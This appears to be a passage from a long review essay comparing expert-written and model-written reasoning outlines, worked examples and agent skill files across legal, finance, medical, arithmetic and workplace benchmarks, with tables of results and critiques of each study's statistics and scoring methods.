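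The two prompts also differed in how much GPT-5.4 reasoned before writing. Raina and colleagues say they ran the third prompt at a higher reasoning effort, although their list of settings shows only "medium" for GPT-5.4. In any case, the model used about 75% more hidden reasoning with its own outline than with the expert's. More reasoning therefore can't explain why the expert's outline got better ratings, but it could explain some of the lead the model's outline had over the plain prompt.

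Three model judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) ranked the prompts in the same order as the students, but on individual assessments their comprehensiveness scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). The judges agreed with one another more than the students did. Raina and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges share their own scoring pattern and can't replace human raters.

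But the students' scores were also an unreliable standard. Any two students' scores were usually within a point of each other, but nearly all were 4 or 5, and agreement beyond chance was very low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.09). If 0.09 is the reliability of one student's scores, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of three students a reliability of 3 × 0.09/(1 + 2 × 0.09), or 0.23. Even a perfect judge would then correlate with that average at only about √0.23, or 0.48. Noise in the human ratings therefore partly explains the weak correlations. The order of the three prompts is more trustworthy because all three students and all three judges agreed on it.

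GPT-5.4, a reasoning model, did better with the expert's outline, whereas most of the reasoning models in the insider trading study got worse grades with the outline they were given. A likely reason is that the Article 10 outline states a legal test for each step, while the insider trading outline gave only headings, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Other recent tests of legal outlines

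Three other studies compared a human-written procedure for legal questions with another one or with no procedure. None included an outline or worked example written by a model.

Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei (2026), in *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles*, returned to the COLIEE bar exam questions with much stronger models. On 258 questions from earlier years, Qwen3-235B scored 84.5% with an IRAC prompt and 84.1% with a five-step checklist made for this kind of question, covering things like exceptions, negations and words such as "all" and "any". Llama-3.3-70B scored 80.6% with a strict six-step procedure and 80.2% with a brief instruction to judge the statement from the article alone. For each model, the difference between the two prompts is one question.

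However, different prompts led to different mistakes. A vote among three prompts for the same Llama model reached 87.2%, and a vote among nine combinations of model and prompt reached 91.9%. On a related task, Alshehri and colleagues report an increase from 79.3% to 91.5% after switching to Qwen3-235B with IRAC. They changed the model and the prompt together, and the tiny effect of IRAC in the direct comparison suggests that nearly all of the increase came from the model.

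Worked examples have done well in the same competition. According to *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (2026), the previous winner relied mainly on few-shot prompts for a Japanese model, and the runner-up used structured examples based on an analysis of cause and effect in civil law.

Vaddi (2026), in *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?*, tested nine small or inexpensive models with a generic outline for answering legal questions: identify the key concepts, relate them to the question, consider the relevant principles and answer. The outline raised average accuracy from 57.0% to 65.5% on ContractNLI, where the model decides whether a statement follows from a contract. But accuracy fell from 53.7% to 37.7% on CaseHOLD, where the model picks from five options the legal ruling that a court was citing.

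Neither change is strong evidence about legal reasoning. Most of the gain on contracts came from one model, Nemotron-9B, which often failed to give a usable answer without the outline. In the run for which Vaddi reports per-model results, the average gain was 7.4 points with Nemotron included and 2.9 without it. The loss on CaseHOLD may come partly from the scoring. If a response mentioned several options, the program could take the first one as the answer, so a model that discussed option A before correctly choosing C could lose the point. Three solved examples without reasoning gave steadier results, with 60.8% on contracts and 53.2% on CaseHOLD.

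*Unpacking Legal Reasoning in LLMs* (Yu, Huang and Shao, 2025) reports the largest gains. It tested four chatbots with six essay questions on Taiwanese family and inheritance law, and a professor and a student graded the answers from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had produced them. With step-by-step prompting, ChatGPT's average rose from 6.50 to 9.17, and the other three gained between 1.6 and 1.9 points. The average improvement was 1.5 points in the professor's grades and 2.5 in the student's.

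Yu, Huang and Shao split each essay question into smaller ones, and a legal expert confirmed or corrected each answer before the chatbot moved on. The chatbot then wrote its essay from the checked results, so the experiment tested more than the outline. Some of the improvement must come from having the right intermediate answers, as it did when Kang and colleagues gave ChatGPT most of the solution. Separating the effect of the outline from that of the corrections would have required another set of essays for which the chatbots answered the same smaller questions without corrections.

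## Expert procedures in finance and workplace tasks

GPT-5.4 covered 96% of the steps in the human rights cases without any outline, so the lawyer's outline could add little. An expert should be able to help more when a model lacks knowledge the task requires, such as the details of a filing format or data source that rarely appeared in its training text.

A text in the prompt can give a model information it lacks or remind it of information it has but wouldn't otherwise use. The rule on withdrawals in the outline for the painting dispute could do either. The difference matters because a model could write its own reminder but can't reliably write down information it lacks. One way to check which it does is to ask the model for the rule without giving it a case to solve. The studies below give only indirect evidence, from what the texts contain and how models fail without them.

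### Flowcharts for a finance exam

Nitarach, Sirichotedumrong and colleagues (2025), in *FinCoT*, gave models flowcharts for nine areas of finance. They tested them on 1,032 multiple-choice questions in the style of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams, which investment professionals take. They call each flowchart a blueprint. The one for bonds goes through six steps:

1. Set the purpose and scope.
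2. Analyse economic conditions, such as interest rates and inflation.
3. Assess the bond's features.
4. Analyse risk and yield.
5. Develop recommendations.
6. Review performance.

A portfolio manager might work like this, but an exam candidate calculating a bond's price needs few of these steps. The economics blueprint suits an exam better. Its steps are to identify the topic, pick a suitable economic model, decide whether the question is numerical or conceptual, and check the answer.

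Nitarach and colleagues also explain each step in their paper, with formulas and the names of valuation methods, but the models probably received only the flowchart, which names the steps and contains very little finance. A single blueprint added only about 140 to 370 tokens to the prompt, roughly the length of the flowchart alone.

The researchers describe the blueprints as expert reasoning, but an AI research agent gathered the material from public sources such as course notes and textbooks. Finance graduates or CFA charterholders checked it, and the team condensed it into flowcharts that charterholders then reviewed. The work took about two hours per area.

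### How much the blueprints add

The experiment compares four prompts. The plain prompt contains only the question, and the second adds a request to reason step by step. The third contains an instruction to put the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. The FinCoT prompt uses similar tags and adds all nine blueprints. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Base models have not been trained to follow instructions, and the last three models have had extra training in finance.

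| Model | Plain | Step by step | Tags | Tags and blueprints | Change from tags alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 54.1 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 62.0 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.7 | 75.7 | 74.5 | 74.2 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 63.2 | 72.6 | 78.5 | 80.5 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.4 | 82.4 | 81.0 | 81.1 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 88.2 | 89.1 | 88.2 | 87.2 | −1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.8 | 77.8 | 76.7 | 75.6 | −1.2 |
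| Fin-R1 | 65.7 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 75.8 | +1.5 |
| DianJin-R1 | 78.4 | 67.7 | 68.8 | 79.8 | +11.0 |
| Fin-o1 | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.4 | 77.2 | −1.2 |

In the best-known result, the Qwen3-8B base model's score rose from 63.2% to 80.5%. Tags alone account for 15.3 of those 17.3 points. Fin-R1 gained 10.1 points over the plain prompt, but just asking it to reason step by step gave a gain of 9.5. Adding the blueprints to the tags lowered the score for five of the nine models.

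Even the last column doesn't isolate the effect of the blueprints, because the FinCoT prompt also tells the model to "reflect and verify" and to name the area of finance. Nitarach and colleagues report that the 2-point gain for the Qwen3-8B base model is statistically significant, but their confidence intervals are too narrow. For two prompts with the same score, they give an interval of exactly zero, as if the model had answered the same questions correctly with both. In practice, changing the prompt will make some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. If 100 of the 1,032 answers changed in this way, chance alone could produce a difference of 1.9 points.

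The researchers also tested each blueprint alone on the whole exam, although each covers only one of the exam's ten subjects. The Qwen3-8B base model's scores ranged from 78.9% with the bond blueprint to 80.7% with the portfolio management blueprint. With all nine blueprints, it scored 80.5%. That score should have been clearly higher than the others if the blueprints supplied missing knowledge. At most, they seem to have prompted the model to work methodically.

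DianJin-R1's large gain probably has little to do with finance either. Its responses averaged 7,200 tokens with tags alone and 1,600 with all nine blueprints. With single blueprints, the averages ranged from 5,500 to 12,700 tokens, and accuracy was generally lowest where responses were longest, falling to 55.5%. Some responses may have reached the length limit before the model gave an answer.

### What skill files contain

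Workplace tasks allow a better test of missing know-how because experts can give an agent much more than a list of steps. An agent is a model that works with files and tools through a harness, the software that runs its commands and returns the results. A skill file is usually a folder containing instructions in SKILL.md and any scripts or reference material. The agent typically sees a one-line description first and opens the rest if it looks relevant.

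Experiments with skill files therefore test more than reasoning steps, because a file might also contain a database address, a formula, or a program that completes most of the task. If such a file helps, that doesn't show that an expert's reasoning would have helped by itself.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) measured how much these files help on 87 tasks in fields such as science, finance, office work and software. Most would take a specialist one to four hours. For the latest version of the benchmark, the researchers tested 18 combinations of model and harness, running each task three times with and without the files. A program checked whether each result passed. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without the files to 50.5% with them, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

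Li and colleagues call the files curated. Contributors took them from public collections or wrote them from their own experience, and reviewers checked them. The project required human-written task instructions and screened them for model-written text, but did not screen the files for it, so some files may be partly model-written.

The size of the gain also reflects how the researchers chose the tasks, because they accepted only those that the files made significantly easier. The benchmark can show which agents use good files well, but such files would probably help less with an average office task.

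### Missing facts and unused methods

Some of the largest gains came from details that a model would struggle to guess. In one task, the agent had to analyse the holdings that hedge funds report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Without the skill file, no configuration succeeded, because agents couldn't find the right filings or misread their tables. The pass rate rose to 68.5% with the file, which explained where to find the filings, how their tables are laid out and how to compare quarters.

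In another task, the agent had to identify flood risks from river measurements. Without the file, agents made up simple thresholds or fitted the wrong probability distribution, and 1.9% of attempts passed. The file named the log-Pearson Type III distribution, which the US Geological Survey uses for this purpose, and listed the exact software functions to call. With the file, 68.5% passed. But this method is in public textbooks, so it was probably in most of the models' training data. The file may have helped by specifying which of several familiar methods to use.

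The pattern across fields is consistent with both explanations. Curated files added 28.8 points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics and 11.6 in software engineering, where models have had a lot of training. In finance, the pass rate rose from 19.1% to 33.3%, so two-thirds of attempts still failed.

### Files that agents wrote for themselves

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could replace the curated files with ones they wrote themselves. The agent read the task, inspected its data, and wrote one or more skill files using a guide from Anthropic, under instructions not to solve the task. A fresh session of the same agent then attempted the task with only those files. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed.

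| Agent | No file | Own files | Curated files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The agents' own files lowered their scores by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while the curated files raised them by 18.2 to 24.8. To find out why, the researchers read a few runs with unusually large differences.

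The most common problem was that the agents did not find the files. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs in the audit, the agent never opened, listed or mentioned them.

Writing also diverted effort from the task. Claude Code did the writing and the solving within the same trial. On a 3D model conversion task, it made and checked a correct output while writing the file. Because it had instructions not to solve the task, it left this output in a temporary folder, and the run ended before it delivered anything.

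When agents did use their files, the content was sometimes wrong. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the agent's file contained a firm statement that the scan was in millimetres and a script to convert the units. The resulting mass was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The curated file included a warning against this assumption. But the researchers changed the test ten days later so that it also accepted millimetres, which makes this a weak example of an error.

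In the clearest success, the agent had to fix a web page whose layout kept shifting. It wrote a file that named the faulty parts of that page and the order in which to repair them, which amounts to solving the task in advance rather than writing a reusable procedure.

The audit doesn't fully explain the drops for Codex and Gemini. A file that an agent never opens can't lower its score, and both agents had written their files in earlier, separate sessions, so writing them took no effort away from the task. Missing results may explain a little of Gemini's drop, but it lacked only 8 of its 261 runs, and counting those as failures would lower its score by only about 1 point. Wrong content could also be more common in the runs that nobody read.

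The experiment is a good reason not to have an agent write itself a skill file in this way just before a task. It is much weaker evidence of how well models write procedures, because the agents so often didn't read the files.

### Model-written files that beat handcrafted ones

*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result on AFTER, a benchmark of 382 tasks from six roles in technology companies. The tasks use 22 skills, such as querying databases and editing spreadsheets. Each skill has two files, one handcrafted by adapting public sources and one written by a frontier model.

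In the main comparison, the researchers put the file directly in the prompt and called the model once, without tools or retries. A task counts as complete only if the answer passes every test. The table gives GPT-5.4's completion rates.

| Role | No file | Handcrafted | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineering | 73.3 | 70.8 | 72.5 |
| Data science | 42.0 | 47.0 | 55.0 |
| Generative AI engineering | 40.0 | 43.1 | 40.0 |
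| Infrastructure | 50.0 | 48.7 | 56.3 |
| Project management | 38.5 | 44.6 | 33.8 |
| Software engineering | 32.6 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| All tasks | 47.6 | 49.0 | 50.1 |

In data science, GPT-5.4 gained more from the model-written files than from the handcrafted ones. In project management, the handcrafted files helped, but GPT-5.4 did worse with the model-written ones than with no file. Neither contrast is very reliable. The percentages are consistent with a subset of 111 tasks with five attempts each, including 20 tasks in data science and 13 in project management. If so, the 10.8-point gap between the two kinds of file in project management is a difference of 7 attempts out of 65, which could come from just two tasks.

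The pattern is stronger overall, with the model-written files doing better than the handcrafted ones for 12 of the 13 models. On average across all 13, the model-written files added 2.7 points, while the handcrafted ones made almost no difference. Belikova and colleagues report an average gain of 2.8 points from skill files, but they count only the better of the two files for each model.

The effect of the files also depends on the measure. With either kind of file, GPT-5.4 passed every test on slightly more tasks, but it failed more tests on the rest. The average share of tests it passed therefore fell from 81.6% with no file to 79.4% with the handcrafted files and 77.5% with the model-written ones.

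### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The two kinds of model-written file have little in common besides having a model as author.

| | Agents' own files in SkillsBench | Model-written files in AFTER |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote them | The agent that would do the task | One frontier model, for all 13 models |
| When | Just before the task or in an earlier session | In advance, for every task that needs the skill |
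| How the model received them | It had to find and open them | In the prompt |
| Tools during the task | Yes | No |
| Human-supplied alternative | A file matched to the task | A file for the general skill, often narrow |

AFTER rules out two of the problems that the SkillsBench audit found. A model can't overlook a file in its own prompt, and writing the file can't use up effort during the task. This leaves the effect of the content, and the model-written files did slightly better than no file. The lack of tools may also have helped, because a model that can't look anything up or run code could get more from a long reference than an agent that can test its work.

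The handcrafted files in AFTER were also easier to beat. The handcrafted database file only explains how to convert an unfamiliar SQLite database into structured text. The model-written one is a seven-section reference that covers ways to combine tables, calculations over groups of rows, slow queries and several programming libraries. A data science task is much more likely to need something from the model-written file. The comparison therefore tests the effect of a file's breadth as much as the effect of who wrote it.

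In SkillsBench, by contrast, broad coverage did not help. Each task had its own files, and the longest ones added only 0.7 points, although just five tasks had files that long. A narrow file works well if somebody has matched it to the task. AFTER has 22 skills for 382 tasks, so its files have to serve many different purposes.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also drafted 288 of AFTER's 382 tasks, which the researchers then reviewed. This could favour the model-written files, because tasks drafted by a model may suit the procedures a model would write. The researchers do not report separate results for the tasks that people wrote.

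### Files written after practice

In SkillsBench, an agent had to write its file without solving the task, so it had no record of what worked. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models that record. A model first attempted some of the tasks in a field, such as editing spreadsheets or repairing software. The same model or another one then drew lessons from the successes and failures and merged them into one file. The first model then attempted new tasks with that file in its prompt.

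The researchers tested six models with files from five writers in five fields. The files raised the score in 75% of these combinations and lowered it in most of the rest. The average gain was 2.3 points, close to the gain from model-written files in AFTER. The largest gain was on spreadsheets, where GPT-5.4's score rose from 37.2% to 51.8%.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a much smaller model, wrote the file in that case. GPT-5.4's own file added only 4.3 points. Across the five models that both wrote and used files, a model's own file added an average of 2.4 points, and another model's file added 2.6. This doesn't support the idea that a model does best with text it wrote itself, at least for files of this kind.

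When GPT-5.4 had to pick the more useful of two files from the text alone, it was right 46.4% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The more useful files tended to describe specific failures and how to avoid them. One recommended storing calculated values in a spreadsheet because some programs do not evaluate formulas. A less useful file offered general advice such as "resolve the contract before coding". When Huang and colleagues told writers to include specific failures, remedies and actions to avoid, the files improved in all nine combinations they tried, by an average of 1.6 points.

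However, practice has to be varied. Belikova and colleagues tested five systems that rewrite skill files after practice. After practising on a single task, no system gained more than 2.5 points on new tasks. With five practice tasks, two systems gained 8.3 and 18.0 points, but none of the other three gained more than 2, and one lost 3.9.

### Files written from documents

A model might also gain know-how it lacks by reading source material. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* with SkillGenBench, a set of 187 tasks based on code or long documents. They kept only tasks that a strong model mostly failed using only its existing knowledge. Six models read the source material and wrote skill files, and a separate model, MiniMax-2.5, attempted the tasks using those files. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts passed.

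Without a file, MiniMax-2.5 solved an average of 13.8% of the code tasks and 23.4% of the document tasks. Files that the writers produced from a simple prompt lowered these averages to 12.2% and 21.9%. Files from the best of the five writing methods raised them to 14.4% and 25.0%, about one more task in each group than without a file.

The tasks were solvable. Before accepting each one, Zhou and colleagues made a reference file, revised it repeatedly based on test results, and checked that a model could pass with its help. Such a file may contain the solution to that particular task, which would make passing easier. Still, the sources contained the know-how, and models that had only read about it rarely turned it into useful instructions.

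Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, made skill files from an agent's earlier attempts at a task and then gave it the same task again. On a selection of SkillsBench tasks, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 50.8% of the time without a file, 72.5% with files based on five successful attempts, and 45.0% with files based on five failed ones. The 21.7-point gain from successful attempts is similar to the gain from curated files in the SkillsBench experiments. But the agent had already solved these tasks, so the files could contain much of the solution. An expert's file is more valuable when the agent has no successful attempts to learn from.

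Jiang and colleagues also examined about 240 runs to see how earlier experience had affected them. In 65.7% of the cases with skill files, the file mainly helped by keeping the agent to a reliable sequence of actions, such as setting up software correctly and checking the output. The file worked mainly by supplying explicit knowledge in only 4.5% of these cases. That share is bound to be low for files produced from an agent's own attempts, since they contain little that the agent could not find out for itself. A file from someone who already knows where to look, like the one on hedge fund filings, could easily give a different result.

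## Models that reason without being shown how

In 2023, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA with Medprompt, a method that drew examples from a library of solved questions and took a vote over five answers. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that a year later OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 96.0% with no examples and no vote. Its score fell when the researchers put five solved questions in the prompt.

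Because o1-preview reasons at length before every answer, it doesn't need a worked example to start reasoning. An example can help only through its content, such as a rule or a format, and it may also make the answer worse.

### Five examples for o1-preview

Nori and colleagues ran each prompt three times because o1-preview's answers vary from run to run. They call the drop on MedQA significant but show it only in a chart. On other medical exams, the examples had inconsistent effects but lowered accuracy on average. The researchers suggest the examples may have confused the model.

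However, the published prompt template seems to have room only for questions and their answers, not for reasoning. If so, the test shows that examples without reasoning did not help o1-preview, but it gives little evidence about whether a clinician's reasoning, or o1-preview's own, would have helped.

o1-preview's 5.8-point lead over GPT-4 also can't be credited to reasoning training alone, because o1-preview was newer in other ways. GPT-4o, also newer but without such training, scored 84.4% without examples, while the original GPT-4 scored 78.9%. Memorised questions are a less likely explanation, because o1-preview also led on 275 questions from a Japanese licensing exam held after its training data ended. o1-preview scored 98.2% without examples, and GPT-4 scored 92.7% with Medprompt.

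Some changes to the prompt still helped. o1-preview did better and used more hidden reasoning when told to take its time than when told there was an emergency and it had to answer quickly. Voting raised its score on every exam. A prompt tailored to medical exams gave a small gain, but this is poor evidence that adding expertise helps, because the prompt lists the topics the exam covers and contains no medical knowledge. It also includes the instruction to "think deeply and thoroughly", which could explain the gain by itself.

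### Three small models on school arithmetic

Pushkin and colleagues compared more kinds of prompts, but on easier questions and smaller models. They tested Mathstral, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on GSM8K. These models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and came out in 2024, so the results were already dated when the paper appeared in August 2026. None is a reasoning model like o1-preview, but Mathstral's developer trained it specifically to solve math problems in several steps.

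The human-written examples were random solved problems from GSM8K's training set, with solutions written by crowd workers, not specialists. For the self-written examples, each model solved all 7,500 training problems, and the researchers kept the solutions that reached the right answer. They did this twice, once giving the model only the problem and once adding "Let's think step by step". The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For prompts with examples, it shows the best score achieved with any number of examples from 1 to 16, averaged over ten random draws.

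| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| Request for steps | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Human-written examples | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Own examples, written without a request for steps | 83.6 | 89.6 | 77.7 |
| Own examples, written after a request for steps | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

Mathstral did best when it was only asked for steps. Adding its best self-written examples, which it had produced after the same request, did not improve its score. Qwen's best self-written examples beat the request alone by 0.7 points, or about nine questions. Pushkin and colleagues give Qwen's best score with human-written examples as 83.4% in the text but 87.6% in the results. If the higher figure is correct, Qwen scored one point lower with those examples than with the problem alone, rather than five.

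Llama, by contrast, gained from every kind of prompt. In one problem, one litre is spilled from 10 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water, and the rest is added to 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. Mathstral worked through the amounts and correctly found 15 litres of water. Llama first answered "16 liters", reached 15 while explaining, then carried on and returned to 16. The researchers picked this problem to show the contrast, and Llama sometimes reasons well without being asked. But a model that tends to answer before reasoning has a lot to gain from any prompt that makes it write the steps first.

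Llama scored 84.4% with 16 of its own examples, 3 points more than with the request alone. If the scores were independent, chance would produce a gap of more than about 2.9 points in 5% of such tests. Llama scored between 81.1% and 82.0% with one to eight examples, so the 3-point gain appeared only with 16.

Model-written examples vary widely in value, even when one model writes them all. Sixteen examples that Llama wrote without the request gave only 72.8%, 11.6 points less than those it wrote with the request, although the prompt format and the filter for right answers were the same. Llama often kept writing after it had finished a solution, and some of its solutions skipped the reasoning. Cleaning up the examples recovered 2.2 points. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how fully the examples show the steps.

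### How the scoring program reads the answer

A program has to find the final answer in a response before it can mark the response. GSM8K's own solutions end with four hash signs and the answer, so a common method is to look for the last number after such a marker. Pushkin and colleagues compared this with asking the model to restate its final answer as a single number, and used both methods to score the same solutions. The table shows Qwen's results with human-written examples.

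| Number of examples | Correct, marker search | Correct, model restates answer | Marker search found no valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 86.9 | 96.5 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 85.8 | 82.4 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 87.6 | 39.9 |
| 8 | 72.9 | 86.4 | 16.1 |
| 16 | 81.1 | 84.5 | 4.6 |

With one example, Qwen scored 3.0% by the marker search and 86.9% by the second method. More examples raised the marker-search score by teaching Qwen where to put the hash signs rather than how to solve arithmetic problems. Its actual accuracy hardly changed and was lowest with 16 examples. A sentence describing the answer format fixed most of the problem. With that sentence, the marker search found a valid answer at least 99% of the time, even with one example.

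Scoring errors can also make examples look more helpful than they are. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that widely used scoring software took the last number in a response as the answer to a GSM8K problem. Their prompts told models to put the answer in a box, but without examples the models often wrote another number after the box, so the software marked correct answers as wrong. This made the eight examples that Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 seem to help. When Cheng and colleagues scored the number in the box instead, the prompt without examples scored higher.

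In another test, scores fell as more of the examples' text was replaced with "xxx", but keeping only the phrase "So the answer is" still gave some benefit under the faulty scoring. The examples were mainly teaching the models how to end a response. Any comparison of expert-written and model-written examples can go wrong in the same way if only one set ends in the form the scoring program expects.

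### Guidance and distraction

Pushkin and colleagues explain their results as a balance between guidance and distraction. An example guides a model towards writing steps, but it also makes the model adapt to someone else's style, follow a format and process text about an unrelated problem. For a model that wouldn't otherwise write steps, the guidance helps more than the distraction hurts. As models learn to write steps without being asked, they stop needing the guidance, but the example still distracts them.

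This fits the results for human-written examples, which raised Llama's score by 13 points over the bare problem but lowered Mathstral's by almost 10. It also fits the results of asking for steps, which added 14.1 points for Llama but only 2.3 for each of the other two models. Pushkin and colleagues expect that even this request will eventually stop helping.

The evidence on what distracts the models is more mixed. Unrelated text in the prompt can't be much of a problem by itself, because Mathstral's own examples were also about unrelated problems and barely lowered its score. Format seems to matter for Qwen. When the researchers added an instruction about the answer format to its human-written examples, its accuracy fell by 1.8 to 4.8 points, even though they read the answers correctly with and without the instruction. But the same instruction slightly raised the accuracy of Mathstral, the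 model that human-written examples hurt most.

Another possibility is that the human solutions were too brief. A model that imitates a terse solution writes fewer steps and so does less computation before it answers. Cheng and colleagues saw signs of this in Ministral-8B, which seemed to copy the simplified reasoning in its examples. If brevity is the cause, longer human solutions should do less harm, but lengthening them would not remove a clash of styles. Pushkin and colleagues did not vary the length of the examples, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

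### Examples from stronger models

Crowd workers' solutions may be too easy to teach a capable model anything. Cheng and colleagues tested this by giving three Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, examples written by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1. They used problems from GSM8K and from MATH, which is harder. Every prompt, with or without examples, included an instruction to reason step by step.

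Examples written by the stronger models generally worked better than traditional ones. In a few settings they also beat the prompt without examples, as when the largest model was given six MATH solutions written by Qwen2.5-Max, but they usually gave little or no gain. The models also did not pick up DeepSeek-R1's self-checking. Seven ways of choosing examples from the training sets, including picking the most similar or the most complex problems, did about as well as using no examples, or worse.

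Examples clearly helped three weaker models, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and two older 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and the first Qwen, even after Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring. This agrees with the findings of 2022 and suggests that the models changed, not that the early experiments were wrong.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models ignore the examples. When they replaced half the words in the examples with "XXX" or shuffled all the words, accuracy barely fell in most settings. They also found that Qwen2.5-7B gave little weight to the examples when computing its next token.

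But the examples did affect individual answers. Llama-3.1-8B made almost the same number of mistakes on GSM8K with eight examples as with none, but only 91 mistakes occurred both times. Another 92 occurred only without examples and 91 only with them, so the examples corrected about as many answers as they spoiled. A model that ignored the examples would have made the same mistakes both times. Still, any change of wording might have a similar effect, so this doesn't show that the models learned from the examples. Cheng and colleagues also used at most eight examples, far fewer than the 128 that Chung and colleagues gave to Qwen3.

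### Which tasks gain from written steps

Even before reasoning models, asking a model to write out its steps produced large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. Sprague, Yin and colleagues found this in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), which combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, which includes law and medicine, models did almost as well when they answered directly, except when the question or the response contained an equals sign.

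For many legal and medical exam questions, then, an expert-written prompt can't help an ordinary model much just by making it write out steps. The prompt has to add a fact, a rule or a better method. Reasoning can still be useful in these fields, since o1-preview's accuracy on medical exams tended to rise when it reasoned for longer. Unlike most earlier models, it had been trained to use reasoning steps.

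A 2025 report from the Wharton School, subtitled *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, found that asking ordinary models to reason step by step usually raised their average accuracy a little, but sometimes made them miss questions they would otherwise have got right. Reasoning models gained little or nothing from being asked and took longer to answer.

### An outline for patent claims

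Exams have short answers. Drafting a patent claim, the part of a patent that defines what it protects, is closer to a lawyer's daily work. In *When Reasoning Hurts Legal Drafting*, Jiang, Sun and Goetz (2026) gave models the technical description of an invention and asked for the claims. Their outline has three steps:

1. Identify the key technical features and rank them by importance.
2. Organise the features by function and dependency.
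3. Write the claims in formal patent language.

Two prompts used the outline. One told the model to think through the steps but output only the claims, and the other had it write out its thinking first. Patent attorneys compared 120 samples with the claims the patent office had granted and scored them from 0 to 100 for content, logic and language. The table shows the average scores.

| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Mixtral-8×7B | GPT-4o |
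|---|---|---|---|
| No outline | 82.0 | 84.7 | 87.5 |
| Outline, claims only | 82.3 | 85.5 | 92.7 |
| Outline, thinking written out | 82.1 | 84.8 | 90.5 |

GPT-4o gained 5.2 points from the outline when it wrote only the claims. The scores within each group varied by only about 2 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The two smaller models gained less than a point.

Jiang, Sun and Goetz describe the claims-only version as internal reasoning. But GPT-4o is not a reasoning model and has no hidden text in which to work through three steps, so it wrote the claims directly. The outline must have helped mainly by giving GPT-4o a different target. The particular steps made little difference. When the researchers removed them one at a time, the scores stayed between 91.5 and 93.1, and the highest came from leaving out the first.

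They argue that written reasoning hurts because it loses details that a patent claim needs. One patent covers a container that keeps an artificial eye lens moist with water held in small blind holes. When GPT-4o wrote only the claims, it named the holes. In its written reasoning, it described them vaguely as "water reservoir systems". Across 80 samples, GPT-4o's written list of features contained only 58% of those in the granted claims.

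The researchers overstate their case when they say that later steps can't recover a detail once the written thinking omits it. The full description is still in the prompt, and in this case the final claims mention the container's tray and walls although the thinking does not. The attorneys scored the version with written thinking 3 points above the one without an outline, but a model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored it 5.5 points below. The title's claim that reasoning hurts depends on whose scores are right, unless it means only that writing the steps down does worse than leaving them out.

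The study is recent, but it used older models, none of which is a reasoning model. The outline also contains little legal expertise. Jiang, Sun and Goetz explain that each dependent claim must narrow the claim it builds on and that the description must support every element, but the prompt includes neither requirement.

### What developers advise

According to Nori and colleagues, OpenAI began with o1 to discourage users from asking for step-by-step reasoning, and warned that too much retrieved material could lower the model's accuracy. Its advice on worked examples is milder, and users should first try prompting reasoning models without them, according to *Appendix 01*, a summary of OpenAI's guidance on a personal website. For its models that don't reason before answering, OpenAI still recommends more explicit instructions on how to do a task in *Prompt engineering*.

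For newer models, OpenAI warns against specifying the process too closely. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing a good result, the constraints, the available evidence and what the answer should contain, then letting the model choose its own path. Older prompts often prescribe too many steps, which can narrow the model's search or make its answers mechanical. Eric Provencher, who works on developer experience at OpenAI, made the same point about GPT-6 in October 2026: "Overly specific guidance can now hinder results where it previously helped" (quoted in *OpenAI Publishes Model Guide for GPT-6 Family*, 2026). He tells users in *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* to revisit their accumulated instructions, including skill files.

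One reason to do so is that GPT-6 Astra follows instructions more closely than earlier models. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI warns that an unclear or conflicting line in a skill file can make the model stop work early, and strongly recommends checking such files. The same page has advice on stating the scope of a task, the writing style and which instructions take priority, but no recommendation for or against worked examples. Even harmless instructions can go out of date. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* that OpenAI suggests reconsidering old requests to be concise, because GPT-6.2 Astra writes more concisely by default.

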